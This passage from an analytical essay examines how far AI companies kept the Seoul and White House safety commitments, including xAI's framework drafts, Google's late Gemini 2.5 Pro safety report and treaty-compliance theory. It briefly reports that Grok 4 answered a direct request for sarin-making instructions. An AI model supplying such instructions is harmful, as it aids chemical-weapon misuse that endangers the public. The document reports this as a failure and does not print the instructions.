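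Counting both substitutes would raise the total to 14 of 20. METR leaves IBM out because the signatories had promised frameworks for managing severe risks, and IBM's summary is not one. We also can't learn from a description of existing practice whether the promise changed anything.

Eight of the ten companies that had also signed the White House commitments published a framework, but only four of the ten that signed just the Seoul commitments did. The six companies that scored highest on the White House commitments all published one.

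METR still counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. The newest evidence, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses material collected until 3 June 2026 and covers only seven of the signatories. Of these, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several of the index's seven reviewers share its concerns. One of the index's indicators records who at each company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence. This is a reason to be cautious about the index's letter grades, but it hardly affects the findings on whether a company has published a document, on which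 the index and METR agree.

### Around the deadline or not at all

METR had counted twelve frameworks by March 2025, so if xAI's draft is included, no company on the list was more than seven weeks late. The total stayed at twelve for the rest of the year.

This doesn't quite fit the managerial school's explanation. If companies missed the deadline because they needed more time or expertise, some should have published later in 2025. MiniMax and 01.ai signed only days before the deadline, which gives them an excuse for missing it but doesn't explain why they still hadn't published ten months later. Nvidia and Magic signed at the same time, and both published.

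### What the frameworks left out

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

The ten included Mistral, which had no framework, but also Meta and xAI, which had published something. Since six of the original signatories never published a framework, four of the ten must have published one that the tracker rated incomplete. According to the tracker, every company's risk thresholds were also vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades therefore depend partly on how precise a threshold must be to count, and the Seoul text sets no standard for this.

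Some companies' frameworks also included conditions that were not in the Seoul commitments. Google said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta promised to protect its models from theft as far as was "commercially practicable". A company with such a clause can fail to implement a safeguard and still comply with its own framework.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, so there are probably fewer halt rules now than in early 2025.

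### xAI's draft

xAI met the deadline with eight pages marked "draft". In this first *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) listed tests of dangerous knowledge but wrote most of the thresholds as "X%", with an example in brackets. For a test of practical virology, the example was 15 percent, compared with an average of 22.1 percent for expert virologists. The company said it would set the real figures in a later version.

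The draft also applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limit on anything xAI was building at the time. The company said it planned to publish an update within three months.

That period ended in May without an update. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and the finished framework is dated 20 August, more than three months late. Under the framework (xAI, 2025), a model could be released only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

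The August version included specific numbers, but it was weaker than the draft on what xAI would do in an emergency. In the draft, xAI said it "would" temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running unjustifiably raised the chance of a catastrophe. In the August version, it said only that it "may" do so, so it could leave the system running without breaking its commitment.

There was also a gap between xAI's framework and its product. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, reported that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it was released. About a week after xAI published the framework, the model still answered a direct request for instructions to make the nerve agent sarin, though it later stopped. One answer cannot show that Grok 4 answered more than one in twenty harmful queries, but it is hard to reconcile with xAI's report that the model answered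 at most 1 percent of them.

xAI revised the framework twice more. xAI (2025) updated it on 30 December, two days before California's law on frontier AI took effect, and stated that it complied with that law. In a version effective from 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) wrote that it "will only proceed" with developing or releasing a model if it judges the risks acceptable. This is close to the Seoul pause pledge, although the passage on accepting risks gives no figures.

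xAI eventually put more in writing than it had by February 2025. But the June 2026 version follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the December version follows California's law, so both are weak evidence that the Seoul promise changed what the company did.

### Do companies follow their frameworks?

The counts for this question rely largely on what companies report about themselves. The Future of Life Institute's index rates the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as in progress. It attributes Anthropic's rating to the company's survey response, and xAI did not return the survey. The index does not cover the other seven companies that have published frameworks.

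Meta's rating also shows why it helps to judge a framework's content separately from its implementation. The Midas Project had judged that Meta's original framework did not include everything the company had promised. A company can carry out nearly all of an incomplete policy, and may find that easier than carrying out a complete one.

There is some evidence that a framework led a company to act. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recounts that the company turned on the stronger protections as a precaution, making the weights harder to steal and the model harder to jailbreak. The policy required this step, which took money and effort. But Anthropic still released the model, so this is not a test of the pause pledge.

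### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The best-known accusation of a breach concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out on 25 March 2025. Google said the model beat rivals by "meaningful margins" on standard tests, but published no model card with it. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported the omission as an apparent violation of promises Google made at the White House and in Seoul.

According to TIME, Google published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with specific results, in which it concluded that the model was significantly better at hacking and some other risky tasks but not yet dangerous. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

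In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests.

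Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also named three outside testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that it had given the institute access only after the release.

Google had offered another defence in April, when Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model, and that a model card would come with the full launch. Yet by then Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. If a release on that scale counts as experimental, a company can postpone its safety report for almost any model.

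Whether Google broke its Seoul commitments depends on which one we look at. The text requires companies to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had. Signatories also promised to report publicly on what their models can do, but the text sets no deadline. Even PauseAI argued only that the late report violated the spirit of the commitment to assess risks.

PauseAI's stronger charge concerns the eighth commitment, in which companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. When reporters asked Google whether governments had tested the model, it did not tell them. It answered five months after the release, when the letter was about to come out. Google could reply that the commitment sets no date and does not clearly require an explanation for each model. But answering would have taken very little effort, so the delay is hard to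 excuse. None of this shows that Google skipped the tests or released a model above one of its thresholds.

Other companies besides Google also published late or said little. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. That reading is plausible, since the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. xAI had already published a model card for Grok 4 about a week before TIME wrote, in late August, that the company had released no safety report for it.

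### Why eight companies published no framework

Lack of capacity is the least convincing of the managerial school's explanations here, at least for the failure to publish anything. IBM and Samsung are far larger than Cohere and Magic, which both published frameworks. METR listed xAI's draft even though its thresholds were blank. METR also provides example frameworks, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier, and invites companies to ask for help. Chayes and Chayes recommended this kind of assistance, but eight signatories still had no framework.

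Capacity may matter more for carrying out a framework, since testing a model for weapons risks requires specialists. It may also have mattered at Inflection, but the company knew when it signed in Seoul that it had already lost most of its staff.

Unclear wording is a more plausible explanation for IBM and Samsung. Both published something, and a company that makes AI for phones might reasonably think that rules written for the most advanced general-purpose models barely apply to its products. Any signatory whose models have fallen behind could make the same argument. It would be more persuasive if the companies had made it publicly when the deadline passed, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1.

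The three Chinese companies work under different rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* notes that publishing self-governance policies is much less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI, so companies rely less on voluntary measures. Since August 2023, China has required providers of public chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

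This helps explain why a Chinese company might see little use in a framework, but not why it promised one, because the rules were in force before any of the three signed. The rules also deal mainly with content and security, whereas the Seoul frameworks concern catastrophic risks. Zhipu doesn't seem indifferent to those risks, since its chief executive endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Location alone also doesn't explain which companies published frameworks. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 published one and the Technology Innovation Institute did not.

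Mistral looks most like a company that declined to keep the commitments. The institute ranked it last in its 2026 index and said that its leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models such as its own. It publishes its models' weights, so businesses that use them can adapt them and add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is dangerous for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on this because outsiders can examine them.

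That argument is a poor reason for not publishing a framework, though it is a serious one about who should control AI and may be a fair objection to some of the index's measures. Only Mistral can test its models before release, and it cannot recall the weights afterwards, so deciding in advance what would be too dangerous to release matters more for an open model. Meta has released open models and published a framework, and Mistral was already releasing open models when it signed in Seoul.

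Mistral also signed the EU's code of practice, which asks developers of the most capable models to set up a safety framework before putting them on the market. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with binding law. Mistral therefore accepted a similar obligation when it was tied to a law, but by June 2026 it still had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

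## How to measure the depth of a commitment

One way to measure a commitment's depth is by how far it takes a company from what it would have done anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, so they could keep the promise to publish one by leaving it online. The promise was deeper for Cohere, which had to write a framework.

Measuring this takes three steps:

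1. Choose one promise and one company, and write down what the promise requires that company to do.
2. Estimate the baseline, meaning what the company would have done without the promise.
3. Subtract the baseline from the requirement.

The result applies to one promise and one company. A figure for a whole text would be an average, which could hide large differences between signatories.

### Three baselines

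Estimating the baseline is the hard part. Downs and colleagues used either practice on the day of signing or the trend before it, and admitted that both were crude. Another option is to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

The three comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a company spends 8 weeks testing each new model, has been adding a week every year, and promises to spend 12 weeks within two years. Compared with the day of signing, the promise adds 4 weeks. But the company was already on course to reach 10 weeks, so compared with the trend the promise adds only 2. If a similar company that promised nothing is testing for 11 weeks by then, the promise seems to have added 1 week.

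A company's practice on the day it signs is the easiest baseline to document, but companies often know a commitment is coming and may change their practice beforehand. Google DeepMind, for example, published its framework only days before the Seoul summit. If it hurried because of the summit, using this baseline would count an effect of the commitments as something the company would have done anyway.

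The trend is harder to establish because there is so little history. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and there were three by the summit in May 2024, about eight months later. The Paris deadline came a little under nine months after that, so at the same pace we would expect about six frameworks by then. METR (2025) counted twelve in March 2025. On this rough estimate, the trend accounts for only half of them. Three documents are a weak basis for a forecast, and companies might have copied one another without a summit. But the count stopped growing after the deadline, which suggests that the deadline influenced at least when companies published.

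The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are the obvious non-signatories to compare with signatories. Stelling and colleagues note that neither has published a framework. But the three Chinese signatories haven't either, so in China signing made no visible difference to whether companies published one.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index allows a broader comparison of companies that signed the Seoul commitments with companies that didn't. On its scale, where 4.0 is an A, the seven signatories it covers average about 1.4, and the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average about 0.7. The difference nearly disappears within China, where Zhipu, a signatory, scores 0.88 and Alibaba scores 0.87. DeepSeek's 0.47 is also higher than the 0.33 of Mistral, which signed. One of the index's 37 indicators concerns the Seoul commitments, so signatories may score higher partly because they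 signed. Two non-signatories are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the commitments may have influenced them too, because a company that refuses to sign can still feel pressure to match rivals that did.

### The two texts, promise by promise

The baseline in the table below is what companies were already doing on the day they signed, in July 2023 for the White House commitments and May 2024 for the Seoul ones. The White House commitments covered no existing product, so their baseline has to come from how companies treated their earlier models.

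There is good evidence that the leading companies were already red-teaming. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 account of its methods, and OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The evidence for several other promises is weaker, so the second column gives only examples. Neither text estimates the cost of keeping any promise, so the costs given here are rough judgements based on the work involved.

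| Promise | Who already did it | Likely cost | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House: red-team major new models | Anthropic and OpenAI, at least | Moderate: specialists' time and a later release | Partly, from the company's own account |
| White House: share information about risks | Four companies founded a forum the same month | Low for joining a forum, higher for sharing secrets | Membership yes, what members share no |
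| White House: protect unreleased weights | Probably every company with valuable weights, to some extent | High, but the company is protecting its own property | Hardly |
| White House: reward people who find flaws | Several companies, for ordinary software | Low | Yes |
| White House: label AI audio and images | Adobe and Microsoft were working on a shared standard | Moderate: engineering | Partly, by testing files |
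| White House: report on new models | OpenAI for GPT-4, among others | Low, unless the results look bad | Yes |
| White House: research risks to society | Most large developers, in some form | Whatever the company chooses | Hardly, since the text sets no amount |
| White House: use AI on problems such as cancer | Google and Microsoft, among others | Low: often a business in itself | Hardly, since the text sets no amount |
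| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Low | Yes |
| Seoul: set risk thresholds | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Low until a model comes close to one | The wording yes, the test results only if published |
| Seoul: halt if safeguards fall short | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, on paper | Nothing at first, possibly a whole product later | Only if the company reveals its test results |
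| Seoul: explain what part outsiders play | Some companies, for particular models | Very low | Yes |

Some of the wording ties a promise to what companies were already doing. Under the White House text, a programme against insider threats has to be consistent with how the company protects its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", so the standard depends on each company's own habits. A company that already guarded its weights as closely as its other secrets had nothing to change, even if it guarded them all carelessly. AGORA's copy of the Seoul text repeats eight White House promises and describes them as "current best practices". If that description is right, they required little of the leading companies, though they could still require a lot of a newcomer such as xAI.

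A promise that looks shallow overall can contain a demanding part. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 White House signatories reported what their models could do, which companies have good commercial reasons to advertise. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the list. All 16 signatories also earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. The institute did not exist when the two companies signed the commitments in July 2023, so these agreements were a real change in practice. The commitments may not have caused the change, since the companies also had other reasons to work with the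 government.

For the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework, we can separate the companies that had to do something new from those that did not. Twelve of the 20 signatories (60 percent) have published a framework. Without the three that already had one, that falls to nine of 17 (53 percent). Even some of those nine had a head start, since the UK government listed safety policies from seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, around the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023. METR's August 2024 review covered only the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the other companies still had work to do.

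### Constraining and screening

As with the environmental programmes, signatories may have differed from other companies before they signed. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) says that a treaty constrains if signing changes how a state behaves, and screens if it only separates the states that would have complied anyway from the rest.

Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. The sick will mostly take it and the healthy will mostly refuse, so doctors can learn little about the drug's effect by comparing the two groups' health afterwards. Medical researchers solve this by assigning patients at random, which is impossible with treaties.

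The treaty is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A state that accepts it promises not to restrict payments to foreigners for current transactions such as imports. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had such restrictions in 26 percent of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent.

Much of that change happened before countries signed, which weakens the evidence that the treaty caused it. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in the last few years before they signed. This is roughly what the Fund intended, since it usually encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Even long before signing, future signatories also restricted payments less than countries that never signed.

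Some of the reasons for both signing and complying are hard to measure, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. Von Stein looked for their influence with a statistical model that separately estimates how likely each country was to sign and how likely it was to restrict payments, based on factors such as its reserves and economic growth. Countries that were keener to sign than these factors predicted also restricted payments less than predicted, which suggests that something unmeasured influenced both. After adjusting for it, von Stein concluded that signing had little effect of its own.

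Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Ratifying a treaty takes political effort, and breaking it damages a government's reputation, so mainly governments that expect to comply will sign. When circumstances change, fear of that damage may keep a government complying when it otherwise would have stopped. They added that good behaviour before signing may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments make sure they can comply before they promise to.

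Von Stein had anticipated that last point. Countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards, which is odd if they wanted a reputation for keeping the treaty. I think this counts against a large effect from preparation but doesn't rule out a modest one.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Simmons had estimated in 2000 that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein's model reduced this estimate to about 13 points. When Simmons and Hopkins reran that model assuming no unmeasured factors were at work, the estimate rose only to about 16 points. Selection therefore explained about a quarter of the difference, and the rest came from other choices, such as how the model handled time. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that a flaw in the model made its estimates unreliable.

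They then matched signatories with non-signatories that had the same recent record of restrictions and were similar in trade policy, democracy and other respects. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be small or very large. Matching also balances only measured characteristics, so it does not resolve von Stein's main worry. The evidence suggests that Article VIII both screened countries and constrained them, but it does not show how much it did of each.

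Lupu (2013) argues in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* that the earlier methods have serious limits and that researchers should account for which treaties a state prefers. A similar method might work for AI companies, which have signed some pledges and codes and refused others, though there are few companies to compare.

### Why the first signatories scored higher

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the first seven White House signatories scored an average of 69 percent and the next eight averaged 44.6 percent. These averages use the higher of the two published scores for Palantir and Scale AI. Both groups signed more than 15 months before they were scored, so the first group's extra two months can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

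If they are right, the group with the higher score may have changed less. Suppose the first group would have scored 60 percent without signing, and the second group 25. Signing then added 9 points to the first group's score and nearly 20 to the second's. If both groups would instead have scored 40 percent, signing added 29 points to the first group's score and fewer than 5 to the second's. The published averages are equally consistent with both possibilities, because Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. A score from before July 2023 would have helped to distinguish them.

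The study also includes no companies that did not sign, so it cannot show how much the commitments constrained anyone. It cannot separate the effect of signing early from the effects of other things the early signatories had in common. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent, and the forum publishes guidance meant partly to help its members keep such commitments. Membership could therefore be one way the promises changed behaviour, or it could just reflect which companies already cared about them.

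Screening probably worked differently here than at the IMF. The Fund waited until countries were nearly ready to comply, but the White House began with prominent developers, whatever their record. Signing also took less effort. In Simmons and Hopkins's argument, the effort of ratification discourages governments that don't mean to comply, but a company needs only its executives' agreement, not a legislature's vote. If only companies that expected to comply had signed in Seoul, it would be hard to explain why eight of the 20 never published a framework. Screening for the pledge seems to have been poor, so its compliance rate is more informative than that of a treaty that admits only states already in compliance.

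### Distance from good practice

Another way to judge a framework is to compare it with what a good one would contain. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, did this for all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They took their 65 criteria from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 percent, if it did not mention the subject, to 100 percent, if its treatment was exemplary. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider".

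Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, so a low score doesn't mean a company has broken a promise.

A company that copied the best treatment of each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median. As a simple example, suppose there are two equally important criteria. One company scores 50 and 10 percent on them, and another scores 10 and 60. Their averages are 30 and 35, but a company that copied the better treatment of each criterion would average 55.

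This figure suggests that companies could already do better, since at least one company has written down each of the practices it includes. They could gain the most from copying one another in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best practices combined would score 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. In analysing and evaluating risks, the best practices combined would score only 39 percent, so better risk analysis may require new research.

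These scores don't measure depth, because they compare a framework with good practice and not with the company's baseline. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul average 29 percent, and the other nine average 16 percent. But Seoul may have changed the nine more, since most of them probably started with no framework. Seoul could also account for part of the three companies' 29 percent, because Stelling and colleagues scored later versions of their frameworks.

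If a hypothetical pledge required every company's framework to score at least 18 percent, seven of the twelve companies would have to do nothing because they already meet it, while Cohere would have to gain 10 points. All twelve could comply and still be far from good practice. A pledge to reach 54 percent would be deep for every company, requiring 20 more points from Anthropic and 46 more from Cohere, but it would still fall well short of the benchmark.

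Where an industry is already close to good practice, a shallow pledge is no cause for concern, so it helps to report both measures.

The SaferAI scores cover only what companies wrote, not what they did, and a framework earns points for having a threshold even if that threshold is far too high. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

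### Promises to keep doing the same thing

If depth is measured against what a company was already doing when it signed, a promise to continue an existing practice has no depth. This measure can be misleading, because companies sometimes abandon good practices and a promise may prevent this.

Suppose a company tests each model for 8 weeks and promises to continue. If competition would otherwise have cut testing to 2 weeks within two years, keeping the promise preserves 6 extra weeks of testing per model by then, even though the company has changed nothing. The trend before signing will show this effect only if testing time had already begun to shrink. A comparison with companies that did not sign would give a better estimate, if suitable ones exist.

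Company practices do weaken over time. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and all gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text mentions military use. A prediction in 2023 that the bans would last would have been wrong, though we can't know whether a promise to governments would have preserved them.

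Simmons and Hopkins looked at countries in the first year after they had last restricted payments. Even by their smallest estimate, such a country had a 24 percent chance of bringing restrictions back if it had not signed the IMF's Article VIII, and an 11 percent chance if it had. If that difference is real, the treaty mainly prevented backsliding, which a comparison with the day of signing would have missed.

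OpenAI and Anthropic were already red-teaming when they promised to do it, but that isn't enough to dismiss the promise, because they might have cut back without it. Anyone defending a shallow promise can claim that things would have got worse without it, though, so the claim needs some evidence, such as a rival that cut its testing or a company's internal plans to cut its own.

### Promises that cost nothing until later

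The pause pledge raises a different problem, because a company can keep it without doing anything unusual until a model reaches a threshold.

One way to measure the depth of a commitment to stop is to multiply the cost of stopping by the chance that the company will have to stop. If a halt would cost a company $200 million, and its next model has a 5 percent chance of requiring one, the expected cost is $10 million, which is a fair estimate of what the company gives up by making the pledge.

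If the company reaches the threshold in its pause pledge, breaking the pledge will save it the full $200 million. The penalty has to outweigh that saving, which is 20 times the expected cost of $10 million. Measuring a conditional promise therefore requires both the expected cost when the company signs and the actual cost if the condition is met. The expected cost alone would make the pause pledge look much easier to sustain than it is.

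The chance of having to stop also changes as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A promise to add safeguards in such cases imposed little burden on companies while models were weak, but that burden had begun to grow. A halt was still hypothetical, since the companies went ahead with the releases. But the Seoul pledge was probably deeper by then than when companies signed it in May 2024, even though its text had not changed.

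Companies can instead make a pledge shallower by raising a threshold so high that no model will reach it for years, which removes almost all of the burden they can expect from the pledge. Estimating its depth for a given company requires knowing where the threshold is, how close the company's best model is to it, and what the company must do when a model reaches it. The Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but outsiders rarely have the test results they would need.

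Many frameworks don't supply all the terms. In December 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Naver's and Nvidia's each had a condition for halting deployment or development but no capability threshold to trigger it. Cohere's had none of the three, so outsiders can't tell from it when the pause pledge would apply.

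## Do failures fall on the costly promises?

Companies did much better on some White House promises than on others, and the two schools of treaty scholars would expect different patterns. If self-interest causes breaches, as Downs and colleagues would expect, failures should be more common on promises that cost a company money, slow it down or make it reveal secrets. Chayes and Chayes hold that breaches are seldom deliberate, which would mean more failures on promises that are vague or hard to carry out.

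### Why breaches are worth studying

Downs and colleagues thought that selection distorts a sample of breaches less than a sample of treaties. To see why, suppose companies make 100 promises and have a reason to break only 10 of them. If they break 3 of those 10 and 2 of the other 90, the promises they had a reason to break are a tenth of all the promises but three fifths of the breaches.

The argument works only if someone notices the breaches, and companies have the most reason to hide deliberate ones. Breaches also provide no evidence about demanding promises that nobody made.

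In the trade disputes that Downs and colleagues examined, self-interest explained violations better than confusion over the rules did. Governments mostly broke the rules because domestic industries wanted protection. Few parties, including the governments responsible, argued that European subsidies for wheat flour or pasta resulted from confusion.

Comparing promises within a single agreement also helps. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* compares compliance with the oil tanker rules on discharges and on ballast tanks. Both gave the industry strong economic reasons to cheat, and both applied to the same countries over the same period, so Mitchell attributed the difference in compliance to the design of the rules. The White House commitments allow a similar comparison because each company had to sign all eight promises together.

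### The best-kept and worst-kept promises

On average, 8.5 of the 16 companies met each of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators, but the number ranged from none to all 16, depending on the indicator.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities and joined an information-sharing forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government or red-teamed every listed risk. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of their products.

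This is consistent with the self-interest explanation, because giving officials access to an unreleased model, or giving a safety team real authority over products, is a much greater burden for a company than describing a model or joining a forum. But these promises also differ in how clear they are and how easily outsiders can check them, so a fairer comparison would use promises that are alike in those respects.

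### Publishing good news and bad news

The promise on public reporting comes closest, because a company can keep it only by publishing something. Wang and colleagues divided it into seven indicators:

| What the company had to publish | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | 16 |
| Uses the company prohibits or advises against | 15 |
| The model's limitations | 12 |
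| Intended uses | 12 |
| Effects on fairness and other societal risks | 7 |
| Tests for severe risks | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | 5 |

Companies usually published information that might attract customers or warn them against risky uses, but they were much less likely to publish results that could make a model look dangerous.

Part of this drop comes from the scoring. For severe risks, Wang and colleagues counted only tests for dangers such as biological weapons or harm to children. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published other safety results, such as Cohere's tests for toxic and biased language. Counting those would raise the figure from five companies to ten.

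In the last row, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described how they had tested their models but did not publish the results. Lack of capacity can't be the reason, since they had already done the tests, and the White House text plainly covers "the results of adversarial testing". The companies may have feared that details would help attackers, though five others published results. Some of them could also argue that the commitments did not cover the models in question. Even so, these four cases are the study's best evidence for self-interest.

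### Equally vague promises

The promise on societal research has four parts, and Wang and colleagues call all of them exceptionally broad. Twelve companies earned the point for advancing safety research, 11 for protecting children and 10 for advancing privacy, but only two earned it for empowering trust and safety teams, a gap that vague wording alone cannot explain.

This might be because empowering a team demands more of a company. Many large developers publish safety research anyway, while empowering a team can mean letting it overrule people who want to launch a product. But the scorers also required more evidence for the trust and safety point. A company could earn the point for protecting children by partnering with a child-protection organisation. For trust and safety, it had to identify a team and show that the team had enough resources or authority. The scorers didn't count OpenAI's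 Safety and Security Committee or Microsoft's responsible AI council.

This makes the managerial prediction difficult to test, because a vague promise's score may depend more on the scorers than on the companies.

### Results that do not fit

No company met the promise to help citizens understand AI, which must be one of the cheapest to keep. Wang and colleagues found no relevant programme at ten of the companies, and rejected what they found at the other six. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. Neither company earned a point for it because the description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. Anthropic and Meta had asked members of the public how AI should behave, which the scorers did not count as educating them about AI.

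Strict scoring doesn't explain why ten companies had no evidence of keeping the promise. Eight companies did meet a related promise, to support training for students and workers. Amazon launched free courses, aiming to train 2 million people by 2025, and IBM planned to train as many by 2026. Programmes that large probably cost far more than a modest public information campaign, but people who learn to use AI at work may become customers.

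This suggests that the self-interest prediction should use a promise's net cost, after subtracting any commercial benefit. If nobody punishes a breach, a company may neglect even a cheap promise that brings it nothing and keep an expensive one that pays for itself. Anyone using this version has to estimate the benefit before looking at the scores, because an estimate made afterward could be adjusted to fit any result.

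Another puzzle is that eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Wang and colleagues found this especially surprising because researchers can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of, so a company has good reason to publicise such a programme. The promise is also fairly clear and cheap. Apple, for example, had extended its existing programme to the computing system behind its AI features, but not to the AI itself.

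The clearest difference here is between companies. All seven original signatories earned at least one of the two points for rewards, but only one of the nine later signatories, Adobe, did. All 16 companies made the same promise, so its general cost or wording can't explain the difference. Keeping the promise might have cost the later signatories more, or they might have faced less pressure to keep it.

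OpenAI had the highest overall score but missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and intended uses, which 12 other companies earned. Reporting these should have taken little extra work, since OpenAI had already published a detailed safety report on the same model.

Companies scored well on some promises that took real work. Seven of the eight companies whose models made images or audio earned the point for labelling images. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind a widely used labelling standard. A shared standard has some features of a coordination game, since a label is more useful when other companies' software can read it. Companies therefore had a reason to adopt the standard even without a penalty for not adopting it.

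### How to test the two explanations

Picking out examples after seeing the results can support almost any theory. A proper test would work like this:

1. Divide the commitments into promises narrow enough to answer with yes or no.
2. Ask several people who haven't seen the scores to rate each promise for net cost, vagueness and visibility. Visibility means how easily an outsider can tell whether a company kept the promise.
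3. Leave out companies to which a promise did not apply, instead of giving them a pass.
4. Calculate the share of the remaining companies that kept each promise, and correlate it with each of the three ratings.
5. Check whether costly promises still do worse when compared with cheap ones that are equally vague and equally visible.

The self-interest explanation predicts lower compliance on promises that are costly to keep, while the managerial explanation predicts lower compliance on promises that are vaguely worded or difficult to carry out. Testing for difficulty would require a fourth rating. The test also has to include visibility because the compliance scores depend on published evidence.

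There may be better measures of vagueness and cost than outsiders' ratings. How often the White House study's two scorers disagreed on an indicator would directly measure its vagueness. A record of the negotiations would help measure cost. *The Paradox of Compliance* (Thomson, Torenvlied and Arregui, 2007) studied European Union directives, which member states have to turn into national law. It related infringements and delays to the earlier negotiations, focusing on each state's incentive to deviate and how much discretion it had. The equivalent for AI would be a list of the clauses that each company tried to weaken. The September 2023 text limited red-teaming to what was consistent with "contractual obligations", which hints that someone expected that promise to be inconvenient.

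### A worked illustration

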